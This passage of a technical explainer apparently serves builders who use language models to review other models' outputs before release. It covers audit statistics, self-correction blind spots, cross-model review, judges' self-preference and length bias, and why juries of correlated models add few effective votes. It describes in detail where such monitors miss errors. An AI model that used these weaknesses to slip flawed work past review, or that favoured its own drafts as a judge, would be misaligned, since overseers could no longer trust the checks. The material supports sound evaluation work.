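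Lijo audited 140 AI-drafted briefs and found no errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, and Lijo concedes that counting them as independent is generous. If briefs from the same set were all right or wrong together, the sample would amount to 20 independent audits, and the bound would be 14%.

The rule also assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who finds 80% of errors needs about 375 clean audits to show an error rate below 1%.

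### Auditing a review in operation

Once the review is running, the most direct check is to audit a random sample of the outputs it has released. The auditor needs the source documents and more time per output than the reviewer had.

In the running example, 15 of every 870 released outputs are wrong, so an audit of 300 released outputs would find about five errors. The 95% interval for the escaped-error rate is then roughly 0.5% to 4%. If the people who check the flags also confirm 35 errors per 1,000 outputs, the catch rate could be from about 51% to 88%. This range is wide, but it is based on errors that occurred naturally in current use.

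The builder can fill the remaining gaps by planting a few errors in the normal queue each week, including omissions and other types that rarely turn up in audits. The system must remove these items after review, whatever the verdict, or the errors will reach users.

A reviewer needs a new test after any change of model, prompt or type of task, whether the new model writes the outputs or reviews them. Even a small change can matter. For three of Mahmud's reviewers, asking for the reason before the verdict instead of after it raised accuracy by 8 points on average. When Fox and colleagues moved from their test notes to notes from commercial products, none of the flagging thresholds carried over. The count of clean audits for the rule of three also restarts at zero, because audits of the old system are no evidence about the new one.

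The best way to compare an old and a new reviewer is to run both on the same items and count only those where they differ. Suppose the new reviewer catches 41 of 50 errors instead of 35, catching eight that the old one missed and missing two that it caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so a builder who needs to detect a change of this size should use more than 50 errors.

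## Using one model to review another

A builder who wants a language model as the reviewer can have the drafting model recheck its work in the same conversation, give the draft to the same model in a fresh session, or use a different model. Rechecking in the same conversation takes the least setup, but it isn't always the cheapest option. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that a typical working conversation contains more than 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while a fresh session needs only about 5,000 for the finished text and the instructions.

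### Rechecking in the same conversation

Early attempts to have models correct themselves often failed. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable outside feedback. To test whether models miss their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge to correct them, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user wrote it, but not when it appeared in the model's own reply.

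Tsui measures this blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{share of its own errors the model recovers from}}{\text{share of the user's errors it recovers from}}$$

On average, 14 open models recovered from 64.5% fewer errors when the errors were in their own reply than when the same errors were in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from about 28 of them in its own reply.

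None of those 14 models reasons at length before answering. Models that do had a small blind spot or none, which Tsui attributes to training data with many passages that correct an earlier step. The 64.5% figure is therefore probably out of date for current reasoning models. It also comes from planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a model may still miss most errors in its own text even when the text is presented as someone else's.

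### Reviewing in a fresh session

For the March 2026 experiment in *Cross-Context Review*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of the 30 contained five planted errors, one of each type in the table below. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

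The same model then reviewed all 30 pieces three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews. It reviewed the work once in the same conversation, twice in the same conversation, in a fresh session with only the work, or in a fresh session with the work and the original request. The table shows the share of planted errors it caught.

| Type of error | Same conversation, one review | Same conversation, second review | Fresh session, work only | Fresh session, work and request |
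|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong fact | 50% | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Internal contradiction | 35% | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| Doesn't suit its context | 18% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Readers may misunderstand | 18% | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Something important missing | 20% | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| All planted errors | 28% | 23% | 27% | 22% |

The statistical tests compared overall F1 scores, not scores for individual types of error. A fresh session given only the work scored 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% of a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004). It did not score significantly better than a single review in the same conversation, at 27.1% (p = 0.26), or a fresh session also given the request, at 23.8% (p = 0.057).

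The first version of the paper did report an advantage over the single review. The author later dropped one of that condition's three runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been unedited model output. With that run included, the difference would still be significant (p = 0.043). The reviews also differed in language, with Korean used in the original conversation and English in the fresh sessions. The scoring program matched keywords against a Korean answer key, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

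The experiment gives little support for the claim that a fresh session catches more errors than a single careful recheck does, but it gives a good reason not to ask for a second recheck in the same conversation. A bigger concern for builders is that every arrangement missed over 70% of the planted errors, including about half of the wrong facts and more than 80% of the context errors.

### Bringing in a different model

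In October 2026 the same author tested three reviewers from other developers on these 150 errors: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). A single review by GPT-5.4 scored about as well as a fresh session with Claude, with no significant difference. Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

One fresh review by Claude plus one by a model from another developer caught 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews also overlapped more, with both reviews finding 52% of the errors that at least one found, compared with 37–46% when the models differed. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from mixing developers.

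*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports similar results for a wider range of open models. Checking by a model from another family (another developer's line of related models) often helped more than checking by the same model or one from the same family. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. A builder who can add only one review would therefore do well to choose a model from a different family, but not a much weaker one just for variety.

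### Reviewing research papers

A reviewer can produce pages of sensible comments without checking much. Alharbi's August 2026 audit tested for this using papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers, 55 of which also had versions with planted errors, 145 in all. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it disagreed with the results. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or made the text contradict a figure. Each altered paper still contained evidence contradicting its errors, and a review counted as catching an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

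When given an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding a sentence that told them to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. There is little reason to leave out such a short instruction, but even with it the models missed 78% of the errors.

Catch rates varied widely by type of error. Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, so its lead is somewhat suspect, although a person who rechecked 63 of those judgments agreed with 92% of them. Adding the figures lowered the catch rate and raised the papers' scores. Half of the reviews written without the figures still described figures.

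Alharbi also varied the authors' names and affiliations to see whether the models deferred to prestige. Some copies listed authors from highly ranked universities, some listed authors from invented small institutions, and some listed no authors. The average scores differed by at most 0.06 on a ten-point scale, and the differences in error detection were not significant. Hiding the authors would not have helped these models find more errors, though it is still a sensible habit.

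Both models are old by late 2026, and a newer one did much better on a similar task. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, then removes false alarms. It caught 60% of 90 errors planted in the team's own papers. The researchers also examined 316 of its flags on published papers and confirmed 83% as real mistakes. The planted errors differed from Alharbi's, so the two catch rates don't measure progress directly. Part of the improvement may also come from the instructions, which told the model to look only for objective mistakes and ignore novelty and style.

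### When checking is easier than writing

Much review relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than coming up with it. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes a while, for example, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 89 × 97 gives the right number. A reviewer can also do useful work without understanding all of a draft, because a single flaw is enough to reject it.

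Approving a draft is harder than rejecting one, because the reviewer has to check every claim and notice what is missing. Some claims can only be checked by working out the answer again, and a reviewing model that makes the same mistake will probably approve the draft.

Even strong models can do little better than guess when reviewing code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether finished software was correct, without telling them who had written it. The agents were right 53% of the time. Mahmud's reviewers, described earlier, did far better on small hardware modules. One likely reason is that Cuadron and Gupta's code came from agents that submit their work once their own tests pass, so the easy bugs were already gone. A review that follows the writer's own checks will usually face the same problem, so its catch rate on raw drafts will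 overstate how well it works.

### Judges that favour their own kind

A judge that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two by having eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. For each answer, the self-preference of the model that wrote it is

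$$D=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} r_k-r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_k$ is the rank from each of the other seven judges and $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the answer's own author. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author puts it third, $D$ is 2. Everyone is ranking the same answer, so a model gets no extra credit for writing well.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same. The models seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model's ranking of its own answer may sometimes have been the better one.

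A model's ranking of eight answers also doesn't show whether it would approve any one of them for release. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores everything strictly. If release required a fixed minimum score, Terra might block more of its own drafts than another model would. Builders therefore need to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, both in its own drafts and in other models' drafts.

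Some apparent self-preference comes from the difficulty of the question. A judge that got a question wrong will often struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. The judges voted for the substitute nearly as often as for their own answer. On average, difficulty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, though the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Asking the judge to reason before voting reduced the remaining self-preference in some cases and increased it in others. If the same holds for newer models, a reviewer from another developer will help little on questions it would also get wrong.

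The favouritism extends to similar models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family showed a preference for a relative. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, went beyond family names and measured how alike two models' answers are:

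$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa. $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

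Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

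Builders can also use $\kappa_p$ to choose a reviewer. They can run the drafting model and each candidate on the same set of questions, then look for a capable candidate with a low $\kappa_p$ relative to the drafting model. Such candidates may be getting harder to find, because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Order and length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguished judges that compare two answers from judges that grade one. A judge that compares answers may favour the one it reads first, which can be tested by swapping the answers and counting how often the verdict changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists this positional bias among judges' systematic errors. Judging each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes most of the risk, but requires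 twice as many judgments. Shuffling the order avoids the extra judgments but evens out the bias only over many comparisons. Positional bias matters when the system writes several drafts and a judge picks one, but not when there is only one draft to review.

Length can affect the verdict on a single draft too. In the medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for the question, the judge, the order and the model that wrote it. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can be more complete. But the team also cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave high scores to long answers that belonged to unrelated questions.

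Benchmark builders can correct average scores for length, but that doesn't correct a verdict on an individual output. For pre-release review, asking the judge to check specific claims makes more sense than asking for an overall impression. A simple test for length bias is to add accurate but useless paragraphs to outputs with known errors and see whether the judge catches fewer of those errors.

### How many human labels a judge can save

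Builders also use judges to estimate how often a model is right, so that people have to label fewer outputs by hand. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An estimate that would take 1,000 labels without a judge still takes at least 500 with such a judge, however many outputs it marks.

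The method works as follows. The judge marks a large number of outputs, and people label a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the judge's average is off, and the builder corrects for it. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge makes each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The factor is then at most two.

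This limit has very little bearing on how well a reviewer catches individual errors. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right, and a reviewer flags all 50 wrong outputs along with 50 correct ones. The reviewer catches every error, but its verdicts are right 95% of the time, no more often than the model's outputs, so the limit applies and the reviewer can save about 47% of the human labels. The reviewer in the running example would save only about 15% of the labels, although it cuts the error rate among released outputs by about two-thirds.

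The result does rule out replacing the human audit with a judge of this kind. The limit loosens when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label as useful as up to four. In experiments with 2024 models on multiple-choice questions, the factor generally stayed below two unless a much stronger model assessed a weaker one.

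A weaker judge can also rank better models below worse ones. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. If the models it judges get right everything that it does, plus some questions it gets wrong, it marks them wrong exactly where they improve on it, so the best model gets the lowest score. A reviewer that works this way would wrongly flag the drafting model's correct answers to the hardest questions, and if it could also rewrite them, it would replace them with its own mistakes.

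## Taking a vote among several models

When one reviewer on a jury treats its own wrong answer as correct, the others can outvote it, as long as they don't make the same mistake.

### The case for a jury

In early 2024, researchers who wanted a model to grade answers usually chose GPT-4, which was capable but expensive. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested three smaller models from different companies instead. Each model graded the answers separately. The team then took the majority verdict on questions with a right answer, and averaged the scores when the models rated answers from 1 to 5.

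The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with those of human graders on three sets of factual questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

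The jury did better than GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much at the prices of the time. It was also more even-handed, in that its estimates of various models' accuracy differed from the human figures by a more constant amount than any single judge's did.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes the jury look somewhat better than it is. The judges had the correct answer, so they mostly had to check whether the response contained it, and GPT-4 seems to have overcomplicated this. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone also did nearly as well as the jury on two datasets and slightly better on the third. The experiment is good evidence that cheap models can replace an expensive one at an easy grading task, but weaker evidence that the voting itself helped.

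### Why voting should help

The theoretical argument for voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that several judges choose between two verdicts, that each is right with the same probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one judge's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others are wrong. If $p$ is above one half, a majority of three or more is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For an odd number of judges $k$, the majority is right with probability

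$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

If three judges are each independently right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, which add up to 0.896. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

If $p$ is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time, and a vote of five is right 32% of the time.

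In pre-release review, the theorem applies separately to wrong and correct outputs. The table assumes that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that three reviewers make independent mistakes, each with the 70% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier examples.

| Rule for flagging an output | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer alone | 35 | 95 |
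| At least one of three objects | 49 | 257 |
| At least two of three object | 39 | 27 |
| All three object | 17 | 1 |

A majority vote catches a few more errors than one reviewer, but its main benefit is removing most false alarms. Builders who care more about missed errors can flag an output after a single objection, but this causes many more false alarms.

Majority voting is a poor way to catch errors that judges usually miss. A single review in *Cross-Context Review* caught about 20% of planted omissions. If three independent judges each catch 20%, a majority vote catches only 10%, while flagging an output when any judge objects catches 49%. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that approved outputs too readily. Majority voting reduced their worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Flagging an output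 when at least 4 of the 14 objected reduced it to 2.8%.

Majorities are even harder to reach when judges have to locate the defect. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), majority voting found only 38–63% of the defects in models' reasoning because judges seldom marked exactly the same step.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Real judges don't make independent mistakes, mainly because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but has a 95% chance of being right on three quarters of the outputs and a 35% chance on the other quarter. The harder outputs contain some trap, such as an outdated fact that most models learned in training. Within each group of outputs, the judges' mistakes are independent.

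| Judges | Majority right, all mistakes independent | Majority right, a quarter of outputs contain a trap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 79.3% |

Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right on the easy outputs, where there was little room to improve, and more likely to be wrong on the others. A jury of nine does slightly worse than a single judge. The same thing happens when a builder runs one model many times and takes a vote. Even if the runs are independent, adding more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely on any output that the model misjudges more than half the time.

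The correlation between two judges' mistakes is the phi coefficient,

$$\phi=\frac{w-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of items that each judge gets wrong, and $w$ is the share that both get wrong. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example, each judge is wrong 20% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would coincide on 4% of outputs. They actually coincide on 10.75%, so $\phi$ is (0.1075 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.42.

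Averaging $k$ independent verdicts divides their variance by $k$. If the verdicts are correlated, averaging them divides the variance by a smaller number, the effective votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the average over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics, which uses it because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with an average $\phi$ of 0.391, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. The number of effective votes stays below $1/\phi$, which is 2.56 here, however many judges a builder adds.

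The number of effective votes doesn't determine how accurate the majority will be. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a hypothetical jury of three in which all are right on 50% of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between judges is high, at 0.52. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent judges, because whenever the judges don't all agree, only one of them is wrong and the other two outvote it. This pattern seems unlikely in practice, but it is a good reason to measure the jury's accuracy directly as well as its effective votes.

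### Nine judges with about two effective votes

The figures in the last calculation come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges belonged to seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On two of the four tasks, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one statement implied another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking a claim against a source. On AlphaNLI they chose the likelier of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two responses. Each task had 1,000 items. In all except RewardBench, each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

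| Task | Effective votes | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury matched its best member on one task and did worse on the other three. For the last column, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. On the first three tasks, the simulation treated easy, medium and hard items separately, based on how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three, so the judges weren't just struggling with the items that people find hard.

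On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer for 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split votes, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. But a builder who lets every unanimous approval through should expect some errors, so *JuryProbe* (2026) sends approvals with a high risk of false consensus to grounded checks.

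Rewording the prompt or changing how much randomness the models used barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94. Whether two judges came from the same company was a poor guide to how independent they were. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini (0.60), and the least correlated pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout (0.16), each combined models from different companies.

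Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tasks with human labels, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because it defines the annotators' most common answer as correct, so only the models can be wrong as a group. The calculation also draws labels at random from the pool for each item instead of following the same ten people across items. A fairer test would need correct answers that don't come from the annotators.

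The ambiguous labels also affect the main result. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 were items where fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer marked correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the jury had only 2.67 effective votes. A more important limitation is that the judges were choosing between two or three labels. Judges who review a long report can notice different faults, so their mistakes may overlap less.

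### Evidence from other models

The models in Kohli's jury are old by now, but the problem isn't limited to them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, according to Kohli, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each pick one of the three wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found, as Goel and colleagues did, that more capable models make similar mistakes, even when they come from different providers. Replacing the judges with better models may therefore raise each judge's accuracy without making the votes more independent.

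*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The judges graded about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion from nine datasets that people had already graded. The texts included chemistry answers, essays by language learners and chatbot replies.

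A jury of the three language models, which took the middle grade or the majority verdict, never beat the most accurate single judge. It tied on one set and trailed on the other eight, by as much as 12.8 points on the essays. The difference was statistically significant on three sets. Neither higher reasoning effort nor more expensive models produced a jury significantly better than the best judge. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best judge on the same items they used for the comparison, which favors that judge, so the smaller deficits may mean little.

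On 84 errors about which Jev was especially confident, the three language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The jury gave Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84. This is discouraging because Jev works differently from the others, and a builder might have added it to the jury for that reason.

Some of the shared errors may come from missing instructions. The human graders had guidelines that the judges were not given, and on most sets the judges graded more harshly than the humans did. If the missing guidelines are the cause, a better rubric could correct a mistake that all the judges were making, which no change to the voting rule could do. On the essays, all four judges were wrong on 64% of the items, so even a perfect method for choosing among their verdicts would have been right on only 36%.

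### Better than the average judge, worse than the best

A jury can be less accurate than its best member even when all mistakes are independent. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time. The majority is right 86.8% of the time. This is above the judges' average of 76.7% but below the best judge's 90%, because the two weaker judges overrule the best one more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the weaker judges were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time, more often than any single judge.

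Researchers compare juries with either the average judge or the best one, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about juries. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. The jury was right 72.0% of the time, which is clearly better than picking a judge at random but no better than using Qwen3-32B, the best of the nine.

To pick the best judge, though, the builder needs labelled outputs. The best judge also changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI, at 84.2%, but got only 68.3% on the very similar MNLI, well below the jury. And a builder who tests the judges on too few outputs can pick the wrong one. If two judges have true accuracies of 84% and 78% and their errors are unrelated, the worse one will do at least as well on a test of 100 outputs about 15% of the time. With nine candidates, it is more likely that a mediocre judge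 will score highest by chance.

So a jury makes most sense for a builder who has no labels and no strong reason to trust one model. A builder with a few hundred labelled outputs, including enough wrong ones to measure the catch rate, can compare the jury with its best member. Choosing that member on half of the outputs and comparing it with the jury on the other half avoids the advantage that the best judge had in Rao and Callison-Burch's test.

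Labels can also help build a better jury. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 judges, then replaced two of them with lower-ranked judges. Some of these replacements raised the jury's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points, even though the new members were individually less accurate. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) picks a new jury for each item. Trained models predict how reliable each judge will be on that item, and the system selects those with the highest predictions and weights their scores to match. This could work well if judges have different strengths, but it can't do much about an item that all of them misjudge.

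### Giving judges different weights

If judges are independent and the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can't outvote the stronger one. Two judges that are right 80% of the time can outvote it, because their combined weight is 2.77.

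In review, most outputs are correct to begin with, and a judge's objections and approvals may differ in reliability. A flag multiplies the odds that the output is wrong by $c/f$, the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and an approval multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$. For the reviewer in the running example, these factors are 7 and 1/3. With 5% of outputs wrong, the odds start at 1 to 19. After one flag they are 7 to 19, or 27%, as in the first table of this kind. After flags from two independent reviewers they are 49 to 19, or 72%. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance is still 27%, and a builder who multiplied the factors would wrongly put it at 72%.

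Kohli tested whether weighting the judges' votes better could make up for their correlated errors. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any task. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

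Kohli concludes that the problem is the votes, not how they are combined. This is slightly overstated, because ignoring everyone except the best judge is also a way of weighting votes. On SNLI, it would have closed 46% of the gap between the jury's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. The methods Kohli tried closed much less, perhaps partly because weighting by accuracy gives a judge who is right 84% of the time only slightly more say than one who is right 75% of the time. *From Many Voices to One* (2025) models what judges have in common and reports up to 25% less aggregation error than other methods. Kohli argues that this approach faces the same limit but didn't test it. No method can give more weight to a correct vote when every judge is wrong.

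Weights can also come from how consistent a judge is. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open models compare summaries in pairs. Some judges contradicted themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. The method gives every summary $i$ a quality score $s_i$ and every judge $k$ a noise level $\sigma_k$, and assumes that the judge prefers summary $i$ to summary $j$ with probability

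$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

The method then finds the scores and noise levels that best fit all the comparisons, without human labels. A judge that often contradicts itself gets a high noise level $\sigma_k$, so it has less influence on the ranking.

The correlation between the jury's ranking and the human one was 50.5 out of 100 with these weights and 49.4 without them. Gemma-2-9B alone reached 50.4. The weights therefore offset the harm from the weaker judges, but the weighted jury was barely better than Gemma alone. It is still useful to someone without labels, who wouldn't have known that Gemma was the best judge. For pre-release review, the method applies when a system writes several drafts and has to choose one. It doesn't measure whether the chosen draft is good enough to release, and it needs the models' internal probabilities, which Qian and colleagues could get only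 from open models.

Consistent judges can also be wrong. If most judges consistently score longer summaries higher, those judges will get high weights, and the jury's scores will favor longer summaries too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers to check against, there is no way to tell a consistent but biased majority from a minority that is right.

### Handling faulty scores

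Sometimes a judge fails to assess an output at all. It may refuse to answer, give everything top marks, or return text that the software can't read and records as a row of zeros. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports unreadable replies in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed a third of the time.

If a judge fails and its scores count as zero, they pull down the average. Suppose three judges rate a draft for accuracy and clarity on a scale from 0 to 5. Two give it (4, 4) and (4, 3), and the third fails and counts as (0, 0). The average is (2.7, 2.3), so a system that requires at least 3 on both would block a good draft.

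*RoPoLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the judges' scores is smallest:

$$\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z-y_i\rVert$$

In this example it is (4, 3), so the draft passes. With a single score per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, it treats each judge's scores as a set, so it can give less weight to a judge whose scores look plausible individually but whose combination of scores is far from everyone else's. As long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty, their scores can move the result only a limited distance, however extreme those scores are.

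Acharya and colleagues tested this with 13 open models, replacing up to half of the scores with artificial faults. When the faulty scores jumped at random between the top and bottom of the scale, the geometric median beat the average by about 19%. When 30% of the scores had such faults, a jury of three models with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single model with 675 billion. The average did better when judges made only small random errors.

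Natural failure rates were usually far below 30%, so most builders should expect a smaller benefit. Many failures are also easy to detect. When a judge's reply is unreadable, software can run the judge again instead of recording zeros, and this should be tried before more complex averaging. The geometric median is more useful for faults that look like ordinary scores. In a simple pass-or-reject vote, a majority already protects against a faulty minority.

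A vote doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share, since the median will then be the shared mistake. Acharya and colleagues describe correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 as typical of juries with a reasonable mix of models. At those correlations, the formula for effective votes gives a maximum of 2 to 3.3, however large the jury is. They used juries of three for this reason.

### How often a jury will look divided

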